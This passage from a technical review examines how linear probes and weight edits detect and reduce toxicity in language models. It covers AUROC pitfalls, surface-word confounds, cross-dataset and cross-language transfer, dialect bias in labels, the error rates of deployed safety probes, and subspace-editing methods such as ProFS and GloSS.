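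Suppose the projections of toxic and non-toxic comments follow bell curves of equal width, as in the earlier worked example, and the probe uses the cut-off that gives the highest accuracy. A 94% accurate probe would flag about 53% of toxic comments and have an AUROC of 0.94. A 91% accurate probe would flag about 14% and have an AUROC of 0.82. Because toxic comments are rare, the most accurate cut-off is strict, so the probe misses many of them even though it ranks most of them above most harmless comments.

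Cho and colleagues steered GPT-2 Large with a probe whose 91% accuracy barely beats the baseline. Subtracting the probe's vector from the model's last-layer representations cut the toxicity score of the output from 0.42 to 0.22. This may have worked because steering uses only the probe's direction, not its cut-off.

Accuracy is also misleading on other datasets where most comments are non-toxic. *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (2026) counts 8% of Civil Comments as toxic at a threshold of 0.5, so a classifier that never flagged anything would be 92% accurate. Two remedies are to report AUROC instead or to test on equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments, so that guessing scores 50%. *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (2021) balances Jigsaw's data in this way.

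### AUROC on text the model writes

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, report the AUROC of probes on text that the model itself generates. They had Gemma-3-1B respond to toxic comments from Civil Comments and averaged its representations over the tokens of each response. A separate toxicity classifier labeled the responses. They trained each probe on 500 responses and used layer 20, where the probes did best on validation data.

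They fine-tuned the model in several ways and measured final AUROCs from 0.77 to 0.99, each in a single run. After ordinary fine-tuning on toxic comments, probes not used in the fine-tuning had an AUROC of 0.957. A classifier supplied the labels, so these values measure agreement with that classifier, not with human judgement.

Wehner and Fritz also found that probes trained on different samples had low cosine similarity with one another, which is unsurprising when there are fewer examples than dimensions. A high AUROC therefore isn't enough to identify one direction as the model's representation of toxicity.

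### When toxic texts are rare

A detector that does well on a balanced test can still produce mostly false alarms when toxic text is rare. Suppose 1% of 10,000 texts are toxic, and the detector correctly classifies 94% of the toxic texts and 94% of the harmless ones. It flags 94 of the 100 toxic texts and 594 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so only 94 of its 688 alarms, or about 14%, are correct.

In general, if a share p of texts is toxic and the detector is right with probability r on each class, the share of correct alarms is

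pr / (pr + (1 − p)(1 − r))

If a detector correctly classifies 94% of toxic texts and 94% of harmless ones (r = 0.94), then 94% of the texts it flags are toxic when half of all texts are toxic. That share falls to 62% when 9.6% of texts are toxic, as in Jigsaw's training file, and to 14% when 1% are. For half the flagged texts to be toxic at 1%, the detector would have to flag fewer than one in 100 harmless texts while catching 94% of the toxic ones.

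A high AUROC doesn't rule this problem out. If the scores for toxic and safe texts follow bell curves of equal width, a detector that is right 94% of the time on each class has an AUROC of about 0.99. Raising the cut-off would reduce false alarms, but the detector would miss more toxic texts.

### High scores from an untrained model

Maruyama and Pace found that a direction can have a high AUROC before a model has learned anything. They studied 39 published checkpoints (copies saved during training) of the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 7B, from the randomly initialised network to the finished chat model. They used harmful prompts rather than toxic text, though two of their seven categories, hate speech and discrimination, overlap with toxicity.

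For each category, they took 1,000 harmful prompts from BeaverTails, a safety dataset, and the same number of harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. At every checkpoint, they computed the difference of means at layer 15, the layer with the highest AUROC in the finished model. They then tested this direction on about 150 further prompts of each kind from the same two datasets.

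Maruyama and Pace found that AUROC was already very high near initialisation (about 0.9 or above, according to an earlier version of their study), although they had expected it to rise as the model learned. The curves for all seven categories were nearly identical throughout training.

The researchers considered two explanations. They thought it more likely that the direction relies on a few words that are common in one dataset and rare in the other. The other possibility was that AUROC might be saturated, meaning that the classes are so easy to separate that better representations can't raise the score.

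A direction can track words even in a network with random weights. Such a network gives each word w a random vector e(w), and these vectors are nearly orthogonal. Suppose that they have length 1 and that a text's representation is roughly the average of its words' vectors. The direction from harmless to harmful prompts is then

d ≈ Σ (p(w) − q(w)) e(w)

where p(w) and q(w) are the word's frequencies in harmful and harmless prompts, and the sum runs over all words. If a new text h has word frequencies f(w), its projection before scaling is

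d·h ≈ Σ f(w) (p(w) − q(w))

This is a weighted word count. A word raises the score if it was more common in the harmful training prompts, whether or not the network represents its meaning.

To test the word-based explanation, Maruyama and Pace had a language model rewrite the test prompts with different vocabulary but the same meaning. In some categories, AUROC at early checkpoints fell to between 0.6 and 0.8. For violence and privacy, it stayed near the maximum even at initialisation, so the rewriting must have left other cues in place. AUROC on the rewritten prompts was also high in the chat model, which suggests training eventually produces representations that depend on more than the original words.

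Of the other datasets they tried, the most informative paired harmful prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench with harmless versions that kept the sentence structure and replaced only the harmful content. On these, AUROC was near chance at initialisation (0.5 to 0.7 in the earlier version) and generally rose with training. When the harmless versions also changed the phrasing and sentence structure, the early scores were high again. Differences in sentence form, like differences in vocabulary, can therefore separate the classes.

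Saturation alone doesn't explain why an untrained network scores lower when the vocabulary is new or the sentence structure is matched. Saturation and easy cues are compatible explanations, though, because easy cues probably saturate the score. The researchers recommend treating same-dataset AUROC as "a generous and probably superficial first signal".

They also tested whether directions taken from six checkpoints could steer the finished chat model when added or subtracted. A language model judged whether each reply refused the request or was incoherent. Without steering, the chat model refused about 31% of a mix of harmful and harmless prompts. Directions from the earliest checkpoints tended to make its output incoherent and had no reliable effect on refusals, even after the researchers adjusted the directions' size. Directions from about step 100,000 onwards had modest effects, and those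 from the final training stages had much larger ones. Pushing towards harmfulness sometimes made the model refuse almost everything, while pushing away from it reduced refusals only slightly.

A high AUROC at one checkpoint therefore does not guarantee that the direction will steer the finished model. The earliest directions failed to do so, but this is weak evidence that they tracked only words. Training reshapes the whole representation space, and Maruyama and Pace found that directions from distant checkpoints were less similar than those from neighbouring ones. A vector from the untrained network may be little better than a random one in the finished model, whatever it originally tracked. Maruyama and Pace also acknowledge that refusal is only a proxy for harmfulness.

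### Controls for surface cues

Repeating a test on an untrained network shows how much of a direction's score depends on learning. The untrained network's score depends heavily on how closely the texts match. In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) probed OLMo-2 1B, a smaller and older model in the Olmo family, on 240 pairs such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". The untrained network scored below 60%, probably because the sentences in each pair share almost every word. Accuracy reached about 95% within the model's first 4,000 training steps. Reblitz-Richardson attributes this rise to the model learning to distinguish loaded words such as "betrayed", rather than learning about morality more broadly.

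Comparing accuracy across layers is a weaker check on whether a direction relies on vocabulary. The first layers have had little opportunity to combine words, so high accuracy there probably depends mostly on vocabulary. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) reports high accuracy across the layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for many kinds of harmful content, apart from a dip at layer 2.

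A word-count baseline shows how well vocabulary alone can separate the texts. Researchers train a classifier on the words in each text, ignoring their order, and compare it with the probe on the same test set. Reblitz-Richardson did this with 200 harder pairs, in which a mild word changes the moral meaning of an action, such as lying to one's parents to "protect" a brother or to "humiliate" him. The word-count classifier still got 63% right. To test whether the model's representations contained more than vocabulary, Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe on three types of sentence and tested it on a fourth that shared almost none of the key words. The probe still worked, which memorised words could not explain.

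Toxicity directions should be compared with a baseline of simple text features. *Machine Learning Suites for Online Toxicity Detection* (Noever, 2018) compared 28 such features of Jigsaw comments, including punctuation, capital letters and emotional vocabulary, and found that the most predictive was a count of words from a bad-word list. The paper tested no language-model probes, so the result doesn't show how much a probe would add.

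Yang and colleagues ran something close to a word-list control for steering. They replaced their toxicity probe with the difference between the average vectors of five swear words and five friendly words, such as "hello" and "thanks". Editing the models' activations with this ten-word direction reduced toxicity roughly 70% to 88% as much as the probe did at the same setting. Much of the probe's effect may therefore come from discouraging swear words. The comparison could overstate this if Detoxify, which scored the output, relies heavily on such words.

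Researchers can use random labels to test whether a probe would have found a pattern in anything. Hewitt and Liang, whose 2019 work on control tasks Reblitz-Richardson cites, gave each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. A probe can then succeed on new texts by memorising words, whereas no probe could predict shuffled toxic and non-toxic labels on new texts. For toxicity, researchers could choose an arbitrary set of words and label every comment that contains one as "toxic". If a probe learned this rule as well as it learns real toxicity, its accuracy on real toxicity might reflect only a memorised vocabulary.

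## Whether the separation holds on new kinds of text

A direction that does well on held-out texts from its own dataset can still fail on another dataset, because the cues it relies on may be missing there. Suppose a direction detects only offensive vocabulary. On a balanced set where 90% of the toxic comments and 5% of the harmless ones contain such words, its accuracy would be 92.5%. On ToxiGen, where half the statements are toxic but only 1.8% contain a slur or swear word, its accuracy would be at most 51.8%. A direction that relies on topic, length or style can fail in the same way.

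Some kinds of text pull wording and toxicity apart, and they expose a direction that tracks offensive words.

| Kind of text | Example | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Insult with no offensive word | "I'd explain it to you, but I left my crayons at home" | Missed |
| Slur quoted in a news report | A court report that repeats what the defendant shouted | False alarm |
| Friendly swearing | "Bloody brilliant goal, you lucky bastard" | False alarm |

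### From web text to implicit hate

Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues (2026), in *Truth as a Trajectory*, trained toxicity classifiers on RealToxicityPrompts and tested them on ToxiGen. They compared a linear probe with an LSTM, a small neural network that processes a sequence of vectors one at a time and keeps a running memory. One version of the LSTM received the representation of every token at every layer, which the researchers call a raw trajectory. Another received only the changes from layer to layer:

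d(t, l) = h(t, l + 1) − h(t, l)

Here h(t, l) is the representation of token t at layer l, so d(t, l) is what the next layer adds to the residual stream. The researchers reasoned that a representation contains a lot of fixed information about which word the token is, and that subtraction would remove much of it.

The table gives their scores in percent. Qwen3-30B is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token.

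| Model | Test set | Linear probe | Raw trajectory | Layer changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | ToxiGen | 79.62 | 81.99 | 84.23 |
| | RealToxicityPrompts | 77.86 | 82.16 | 79.35 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | ToxiGen | 72.58 | 83.48 | 82.28 |
| | RealToxicityPrompts | 76.46 | 87.56 | 85.16 |
| Qwen3-30B | ToxiGen | 75.16 | 81.93 | 82.34 |
| | RealToxicityPrompts | 77.87 | 86.57 | 79.43 |
| Qwen3-32B | ToxiGen | 62.24 | 80.22 | 81.40 |
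| | RealToxicityPrompts | 75.15 | 87.07 | 77.70 |

If these figures are accuracies on a balanced sample of ToxiGen, all four linear probes beat the 51.8% ceiling for a swear-word detector, so they must have learned more than how to spot swear words. Llama's probe scored higher on ToxiGen than on RealToxicityPrompts, the dataset it was trained on, but this comparison makes the probe look better than it is. Unless the researchers balanced the RealToxicityPrompts test set, a detector that never flagged anything would have scored about 78% there, as high as any of the linear probes.

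The LSTM that received layer changes beat the linear probe on ToxiGen by 4.6 points for Llama and by 7 to 19 points for the Qwen models. The LSTM achieved most of this gain with raw trajectories alone. Using layer changes instead added 2.2 points for Llama, 1.2 for Qwen3-32B and 0.4 for Qwen3-30B. For Qwen2.5-14B, it lowered the score by 1.2 points, although Damirchi and colleagues describe their method as consistently the best on ToxiGen.

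The gap between the LSTM and the linear probe isn't evidence that toxicity isn't linear, because the LSTM probably had far more input as well as the ability to combine it non-linearly. For a 20-token sentence in Llama-3.1-8B, the LSTM received about 640 vectors. In the study's main experiments, which concerned reasoning, the linear probe used only the last token's representation at the middle layer, and the toxicity probe was probably similar. Although the LSTM's inputs were changes between layers, it can recover almost everything a last-layer probe would use, because a token's changes add up to its last-layer representation minus its starting vector.

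A fairer comparison would give a linear probe the same tokens and layers. In related tests on reasoning tasks, the researchers restricted the LSTM to the middle layer, and its accuracy on new datasets was 70.4% or 70.8%, depending on the training set, no better than the linear probe's 70.5% and 71.0%. With only the last token but all the layers, the LSTM reached 73.7% and 76.1%. The extra layers seem to have helped more than the extra tokens. If the same is true of toxicity, the gap exists because one layer holds too little of the evidence, and each layer could still encode its share linearly.

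Damirchi and colleagues also conclude that their method distinguishes toxic intent from harmless uses of toxic words, such as quotation. ToxiGen can't test this conclusion because so few of its statements contain toxic words.

Earlier work on abuse classifiers suggests that these directions may work less well on implicit abuse. *Improving Generalizability in Implicitly Abusive Language Detection with Concept Activation Vectors* (2022) computed directions from small sets of abusive examples and measured how often moving along each direction raised a classifier's abuse score. Directions for explicit abuse almost always raised it. Adding an implicitly abusive example to the set shifted the direction and made the classifier less sensitive to it. The size of this drop in sensitivity distinguished implicit from explicit abuse better than the classifier's own confidence did.

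A method's improvement over earlier ones can also be larger on new datasets than on the one it was trained on. Cheremetiev, Ngo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models that turn a whole text into one vector in *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets*. Their models improved on earlier F1 scores by at most 1.1 points when trained and tested on the same dataset, but by up to 20.35 points when tested on a different one. F1 combines the share of flagged texts that are hateful with the share of hateful texts that are flagged. Since fine-tuning changed the models' weights, these results don't show that a direction in an unmodified model would transfer as well.

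### A new classifier for each domain and language

Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (2026) make a much stronger claim for linear directions in the title of their paper at EACL, a computational linguistics conference: *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction*. They tested eight models with up to about 3 billion parameters. For each layer, they computed a direction using the formula for the best linear classifier from the earlier worked example, but pointing towards unsafe text. They chose the layer where projections onto this direction had the highest AUROC on 100 validation texts, then trained a linear classifier at that layer.

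A logistic probe on Llama-3.2-3B reached an F1 of 0.99 for policy violations in finance and 0.98 in law. Its F1 was lower for social media (0.80 to 0.83) and ToxiGen (0.75). For recognising unsafe prompts in 16 non-English languages, F1 ranged from 0.75 in Arabic to 0.84 in German.

On a balanced test, a detector that flags every text gets an F1 of 0.67, because it catches all the unsafe texts and half of its flags are correct. The 0.75 on ToxiGen is not far above that. On Thai prompts, BERT-base, which was trained on English, scored 0.74 with a logistic probe and 0.53 with another kind of linear classifier. BERT-base can hardly represent the meaning of Thai, so the higher score probably comes from the probe flagging most of the prompts.

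On ToxiGen, increasing the training data from 100 to 5,000 examples per class raised Llama-3.2-3B's F1 only from 0.74 to 0.77. This supports the researchers' conclusion that a single direction does not fully capture implicit toxicity.

Ermellino and colleagues trained a new classifier on 500 texts for each domain and on 200 for each language. Their results show that some linear boundary works in each setting. They don't report how the finance classifier performs on education texts, or whether the directions are similar. The results are therefore compatible with choosing a direction for each domain, but they are no evidence that one direction covers all domains. The new probes also beat ready-made safety classifiers, such as Llama Guard, on every benchmark, but only the probes were trained on labelled examples from those benchmarks.

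The researchers also present a causal test. They took unsafe texts that the probe had caught, moved their representations against the probe's weight vector, and fed the results back into the same probe. Nearly all of them flipped to "safe", while random pushes had little effect. But the algebra guarantees this. If the probe's score is w·x + b, then subtracting α times the unit vector w/|w| gives

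w·(x − αw/|w|) + b = w·x + b − α|w|

so a large enough α always flips the label. The test shows nothing about what the language model would write.

### Probes that learned the form of a request

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested whether probes still work on new datasets, though for harmful requests rather than toxic wording. They trained probes on seven chat models to distinguish Alpaca's everyday instructions from harmful prompts, which came from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. On held-out prompts from the same sources, accuracy was at least 98.8%. On AdvBench and HarmBench, which contain only harmful prompts, the probes caught between 0% and 43% of the prompts.

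In 9 of the 14 combinations of model and training set, the probe flagged a larger share of prompts from Dolly, a set of harmless instructions, than from HarmBench. This makes it unlikely that the low catch rate is due only to a badly placed cut-off, with the direction still ranking harmful prompts above harmless ones. A plausible reason for these errors is that the probe learned to detect questions. The harmful training prompts were mostly questions, whereas AdvBench and HarmBench consist largely of commands, as Alpaca does.

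Other experiments in the study support this reading. The researchers had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of prompts but keep their structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes recognised only 8% to 37% of these prompts as harmless. After GPT-4o also rephrased the harmless versions, the probes got 83% to 100% right. Prompts that shared the structure of harmful ones were hard to classify, as in the Olmo 3 study. Individual words also mattered, as the probes wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as how to kill a Python process.

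A simple classifier based on words and short phrases was 84% to 100% accurate on the original same-dataset tests. Similarly, *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that on most datasets of harmful requests, a classifier that uses only the text does almost as well as a probe.

When Wang, Wei and colleagues asked three of the chat models whether prompts were harmful, the models classified at least 96.5% of AdvBench and HarmBench correctly. So the models could tell the difference even though the probes could not. Perhaps a better direction existed, but the training texts did not favor it over the ones the probes learned. Or the models may work out the answer only when asked, in which case the representation of the bare prompt may not contain it.

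Training a probe on many datasets should help it work on new text, since a cue that works in one dataset will often fail in another. *Latent Undertow* (2026) trained probes for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 28 datasets and tested them on a 29th, repeating this until each dataset had been left out once. More complex probes did better overall, but the ranking changed between datasets, and on one the linear probe caught the largest share of attacks. Results from a single pair of datasets, such as RealToxicityPrompts and ToxiGen, could therefore depend heavily on which pair the researchers chose.

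### Transfer between languages

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, tested whether toxicity classifiers trained on English work in other languages. They trained linear classifiers on sparse autoencoder features from two versions of Gemma 2 9B. Some classifiers reached an F1 above 0.99 when trained and tested on English. English-trained classifiers did reasonably well in languages such as Spanish and Russian, but scored 15% to 20% lower than classifiers trained on the target language. Translating the texts into English first did not close the gap.

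Ermellino and colleagues' multilingual scores all come from classifiers trained on the language they were tested on. This is easier than classifying text in a language the classifier wasn't trained on, so claims about languages depend a lot on which test is used.

*Qwen-Scope* (2026) reports a similar pattern with far fewer features. For each sparse autoencoder feature f, the researchers calculated how much more often it was active in toxic texts than in clean ones:

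Δ(f) = P(f active | toxic) − P(f active | clean)

The researchers kept at most ten features with the largest differences and flagged a text if any of these was active on any token. On English, this rule had an F1 above 0.90 in both Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B. The English features also worked well on Russian and French, less well on Arabic and Chinese, and especially badly on Amharic. They transferred better in the larger model. When the researchers selected features separately for each language, the sets overlapped most in the middle layers and among European languages.

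Some of the features must capture more than the spelling of English swear words, because they also detect toxicity in Russian, which uses a different alphabet. That may be only the meaning that swear words share across languages. The failure on Amharic is harder to interpret, because the models may represent that language poorly. The two studies also used the same multilingual dataset, so any quirks in its labels could affect both.

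### Dialect, identity terms and biased labels

Toxicity classifiers raise more false alarms on some dialects than on others. *How AI Fails* (2025) compared a toxicity model's scores for posts in African American English and standard American English. At almost every cut-off, the model wrongly flagged a larger share of the harmless posts in African American English, so changing the cut-off would not have removed the disparity.

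Part of the problem comes from the labels. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review, describes a 2019 study in which Sap and colleagues examined widely used hate-speech datasets. Models trained on these datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive as other tweets. Annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them which dialect it was probably in. In a later study, annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. The review also explains that group names become false signals of abuse when they appear disproportionately in the abusive training examples.

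These studies tested complete classifiers, but simple arithmetic shows how the same bias can enter a difference of means. Suppose a text's representation is a common starting point, plus a vector u if the text is toxic, plus a vector g if it is in African American English. The toxic direction is then

μ(labelled toxic) − μ(labelled non-toxic) = (q₁ − q₀)u + (p₁ − p₀)g

where q₁ and q₀ are the shares of truly toxic texts under each label, and p₁ and p₀ are the shares of texts in African American English. Whenever annotators apply the toxic label to one dialect more often, p₁ exceeds p₀ and dialect becomes part of the direction.

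A hypothetical dataset contains 9,000 tweets in standard English and 1,000 in African American English, and 10% of each group is truly toxic. Annotators label all the toxic tweets correctly but also label 100 harmless tweets in African American English as toxic, so they label tweets in that dialect toxic twice as often as tweets in standard English. Of the 1,100 tweets labelled toxic, 91% are truly toxic and 18% are in African American English. Of the other 8,900, none are toxic and 9% are in African American English. Subtracting the second set of percentages from the first gives a toxic direction of about 0.91u + 0.09g, where u represents toxicity and g represents dialect.

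The dialect term can have a large effect if g is long, even though the term looks negligible. If u and g are at right angles and equally long, a harmless tweet in African American English lies 10% of the way from harmless to toxic standard English along this direction. If g is three times as long as u, the tweet lies 91% of the way. The effect grows with the square of g's length because g contributes both to the direction and to the representation being scored. A long g is plausible, since dialect can affect grammar and spelling throughout a text, while an insult may take up one word.

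More data would not remove this error, because the mislabelled tweets all push the direction the same way. Pairing each toxic text with a civil version in the same dialect would work better, because g would cancel in the difference. Researchers would still have to check that the dialect stays the same. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found that language models tend to standardise the dialect. If a model writes the civil versions, as GPT-4 did for Li and colleagues' pairs, the direction may capture the change from African American English to standard English as well as the change from toxic to civil. The same study made six models respond more appropriately to the dialect by adding learned directions to their representations. This suggests that the representations contain directions for dialect, which could become mixed into a toxicity direction.

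The formula also applies to identity terms if g stands for the mention of a group. ToxiGen's benign statements partly test for this, since a direction that scored group names as toxic would produce false positives on them.

### Probes on deployed models

Two AI companies have published error rates for probes that monitor their models. Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026). Their plain linear probe, which averages scores over all tokens, raised false alarms on 1.05% of ordinary short prompts. It missed 13.69% of short attacks and 99.13% of attacks inside very long prompts, where averaging dilutes the few harmful tokens. A non-linear probe that used the highest score over any ten-token stretch missed 3.03% of attacks inside very long prompts. Anthropic's *Next-generation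 Constitutional Classifiers* describes a linear probe that screens all exchanges and passes suspicious ones to a second stage. In a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the whole system refused 0.05% of harmless queries. The probe alone probably has a much higher false-alarm rate, since it flags about 5.5% of exchanges, according to United Nations University's *From Catching Bad Words to Understanding Bad Intent*.

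These probes detect attempts to obtain dangerous material, such as attack code or instructions for making weapons, and experts can define in advance what is prohibited. Toxicity depends more on how something is said, to whom, and who is judging, so the probes' error rates don't apply to toxicity detection. The closest parallel to a quoted slur is a legitimate security question that resembles an attack. Kramár and colleagues' linear probe flagged 11.41% of these questions, about eleven times its rate on ordinary prompts.

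## One direction or several: evidence from weights and layers

Many different vectors can separate the same toxic and non-toxic texts, so a classifier's accuracy can't show whether a model has one direction for toxicity or several. Researchers have therefore searched model weights for vectors that promote toxic words and compared directions from different layers. Their results suggest that there are several related directions. The easiest to identify promote swear words and sexual terms, and the opposite directions have little to do with politeness.

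### Toxic value vectors in GPT-2 Medium

In January 2024, Lee and colleagues looked for the weights in GPT-2 Medium that push the residual stream towards toxicity. They compared all 98,304 of the model's value vectors with the probe they had trained on Jigsaw comments and selected those with the highest cosine similarity.

To find out what the selected vectors do, they read them as vocabulary. Suppose x is the final vector from which the model predicts the next word, v is a value vector, m is its activation, and e(w) is the vocabulary vector for the word w. Adding mv to x changes the probability of w as follows:

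P(w | x + mv) ∝ exp(e(w)·x) × exp(m e(w)·v)

If m e(w)·v is 2, w becomes e² (about 7.4) times as likely relative to a word that v doesn't affect. The product e(w)·v is the same for every text, so researchers can use it to rank the whole vocabulary for a value vector without running the model. The ranking covers only the neuron's direct effect on the output, not its effects through later layers.

| Vector | Layer | Words it promotes most |
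|---|---|---|
| Toxicity probe | Last | Swear words |
| Neuron 770 | 19 | Swear words, "garbage", "trash" |
| Neuron 771 | 12 | "delusional", "hypocritical", "arrogant", "nonsense" |
| Neuron 2669 | 18 | "whining", "idiots", "stupid", "smug" |
| Neuron 255 | 16 | "disgrace", "shameful", "coward", "unacceptable" |
| Neuron 1438 | 19 | Sexual terms |

The neurons promote different kinds of words, including swear words and words that express contempt or moral condemnation. Some of these words, such as "unacceptable", are also common in civil criticism.

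Lee and colleagues then stacked the 128 value vectors most similar to the probe and applied singular value decomposition. The first singular vector promotes swear words and "losers", the second promotes words for sexual acts, and the third promotes mostly words for women's bodies. This suggests toxicity has several axes even in a small model. But the researchers chose all 128 vectors for their similarity to one probe, so the decomposition can't reveal toxic directions that the probe missed, such as one for veiled stereotypes.

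They also had reason to focus on MLPs. For 295 prompts that led GPT-2 to produce the same swear word, they projected the residual stream onto the output vocabulary at every depth. The word's probability rose more at MLP layers than at attention heads.

Lee and colleagues tested whether the vectors affect what GPT-2 writes by subtracting a multiple of each vector from the last layer while the model continued the 1,199 challenge prompts. They chose the multiples so that each subtraction would raise perplexity by a similar amount.

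| Vector subtracted | Toxicity (Perspective) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.453 | 21.7 |
| Neuron 770, layer 19 | 0.305 | 23.30 |
| First singular vector | 0.268 | 23.48 |
| Toxicity probe | 0.245 | 23.56 |

Subtracting the probe cut toxicity by 46%, and subtracting a single neuron's vector achieved about 70% of that reduction. The comparison includes no random vector, though one seems unlikely to have done as well. A more serious limitation is that a constant shift at the last layer works much like a fixed penalty on the words the vector promotes, which would reduce swearing even in a model with no general concept of toxicity.

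The vocabulary reading is also less clear in other models. Yang and colleagues took the 256 value vectors most similar to a toxicity probe in each of four models, and kept those whose ten nearest words included at least one that GPT-4o judged toxic. That left 59 vectors in GPT-2 Medium, but only 14 in Mistral-7B, 7 in Llama-3.1-8B and 3 in Gemma-2-2B. So in the newer models, a neuron can align with the probe without promoting any recognisably toxic word.

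### A subspace for each layer

Uppaal and colleagues designed ProFS, their weight-editing method, to find several toxic directions at once. They assume that a text's representation at any layer is a sum of parts. For a toxic text bᵢ and its non-toxic partner aᵢ, the model is

bᵢ = sᵢμ + Tfᵢ + Cgᵢ + noise

aᵢ = rᵢμ + Cgᵢ + noise

Here μ is the direction of common words and punctuation, and sᵢ and rᵢ are the amounts of it in each text. The columns of T are the toxic directions, and the list fᵢ gives the amount of each in text i. For example, one text might contain more swearing and another more sexual language. C and gᵢ represent context, such as the topic, in the same way. Both texts are assumed to share the same context.

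Subtracting one text from the other cancels the context:

bᵢ − aᵢ = (sᵢ − rᵢ)μ + Tfᵢ + noise

ProFS then removes the component along μ, leaving noise and the toxic part, except for any of it that lay along μ. With no noise and k toxic directions, the first k singular vectors of these differences would span the toxic subspace exactly. With noise, the maximum error grows as the noise increases and shrinks as the weakest toxic direction gets stronger. A kind of toxicity that appears in few pairs, as threats might, is therefore hard to recover.

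In the final step, ProFS edits the weights by replacing every value vector v in the layer with v − Pv, where P is the projection onto the toxic subspace. No neuron in that layer can then add anything along the toxic directions, however strongly it fires, but attention heads and unedited layers can still do so.

The assumption of shared context is doubtful for pairs that share only an opening sentence. Their differences in topic don't cancel, which probably explains the words about opinions and nations in GPT-2's third and fourth singular vectors. ProFS runs separately at each layer, so it doesn't show whether the layers share a subspace.

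### A subspace shared by all layers

Duan, Yin and colleagues (2025) argued in *GloSS over Toxicity* that they do. Their follow-up, *Projecting Out the Malice* (January 2026), covers more models and revises some of the claims.

The researchers first tested whether a small set of neurons causes toxic output by zeroing the activations of the 500 value vectors most similar to a toxicity probe. On the challenge prompts, toxicity fell by only 0.08 in GPT-2 Medium and 0.04 in Qwen3-0.6B-Base, measured by Detoxify on the first ten tokens of each continuation. In the 2025 version, zeroing more of GPT-2's vectors sometimes made toxicity rise again.

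They explain this by arguing that the remaining vectors can combine to reproduce the toxic direction. Each GPT-2 layer has 4,096 value vectors in a space of 1,024 dimensions, so even without 500 of them a layer could almost certainly produce any direction. Whether it does so in practice depends on the activations. For example, if each of the 500 vectors added 0.3 along the toxic direction on a given text, and the other 97,804 added 0.01 each on average, the 500 would contribute 150 and the rest about 978. Silencing the 500 would then remove only 13% of the total. Attention heads could also contribute along the toxic direction.

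Another test changed the signs of activations throughout the MLPs. GPT-2's toxicity scores stayed close to 1 when every neuron pushed towards the probe's toxic direction, and fell towards 0 when every neuron pushed away from it. This supports the view that the neurons' combined output matters more than the contribution of a few neurons. The researchers report only toxicity for this test, and such a drastic change may have made the text incoherent.

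They next looked for toxic directions layer by layer. In each layer, they took the first singular vector of ProFS-style differences in MLP output and mapped it to vocabulary words. In GPT-2, several middle layers gave swear words, but the earliest layers gave unrelated words such as "Painter", and the last gave single letters and words like "the". In Qwen3, layers 21 and 22 gave swear words, but layer 12 gave words such as "ratified", and layer 27 gave "Conference", "Broadcasting" and "Historic". They conclude that the method fails to extract a toxic direction in most layers.

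This conclusion may be too strong. The sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, and the published algorithm doesn't include a step for choosing it, so "Conference" and "Historic" could lie at the formal end of a direction whose opposite end is swear words. The output vocabulary is matched to the last layer, so a direction from an early layer could encode toxicity even if the words closest to it don't show this.

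Duan and colleagues give evidence that layers share toxic directions. In GPT-2, they found that the five directions whose top words were most toxic came from layers 14 to 21 and had cosines close to 1 with one another. This is good evidence for those layers, although choosing directions by the same list of words favours similar ones. *Projecting Out the Malice* compares more layers and finds that toxic directions are almost identical between layers 13 and 14 in GPT-2 and between layers 20 and 21 in Qwen3, but that others are less alike.

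The second reason is weaker. The team averaged each layer's activations over 1,000 Wikipedia sentences, added 100 times a toxic direction from a middle layer, and read the result as vocabulary. Swear words appeared at both early and late layers. But if x is the average and d the direction, the score of a word w is

e(w)·(x + 100d) = e(w)·x + 100 e(w)·d

When the second term is large enough, d alone determines the top words, regardless of x. No layer processes the altered vector, so the test can't show that early and late layers use the direction.

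### GloSS and its results

The editing method, GloSS, builds a single subspace from all the layers in three steps.

1. At each layer, it subtracts the MLP outputs for 500 pairs of toxic and non-toxic texts, filters out common words as ProFS does, and takes the leading singular vectors as candidates.
2. It reads each candidate as vocabulary and scores it by the share of its top words that appear on a list of bad words.
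3. It pools the candidates that score well above average, applies PCA to them, and keeps enough components to explain 75% or 80% of their variance. It then removes this subspace from the MLP weights of all but the earlier layers.

The table gives Detoxify scores on the challenge prompts for the six models in *Projecting Out the Malice*. The random subspaces have the same number of dimensions as the toxic subspaces and are orthogonal to them.

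| Model | Unedited | Random subspace | ProFS | GloSS | Dimensions removed by GloSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | 0.453 | 0.458 | 0.374 | 0.283 | 5 of 4,096 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.427 | 0.413 | 0.296 | 0.245 | 7 of 4,096 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.424 | 0.414 | 0.231 | 0.228 | 8 of 3,584 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.471 | 0.473 | 0.277 | 0.262 | 12 of 2,560 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.452 | 0.462 | 0.317 | 0.253 | 8 of 4,096 |
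| Qwen3-14B | 0.469 | 0.473 | 0.227 | 0.214 | 14 of 5,120 |

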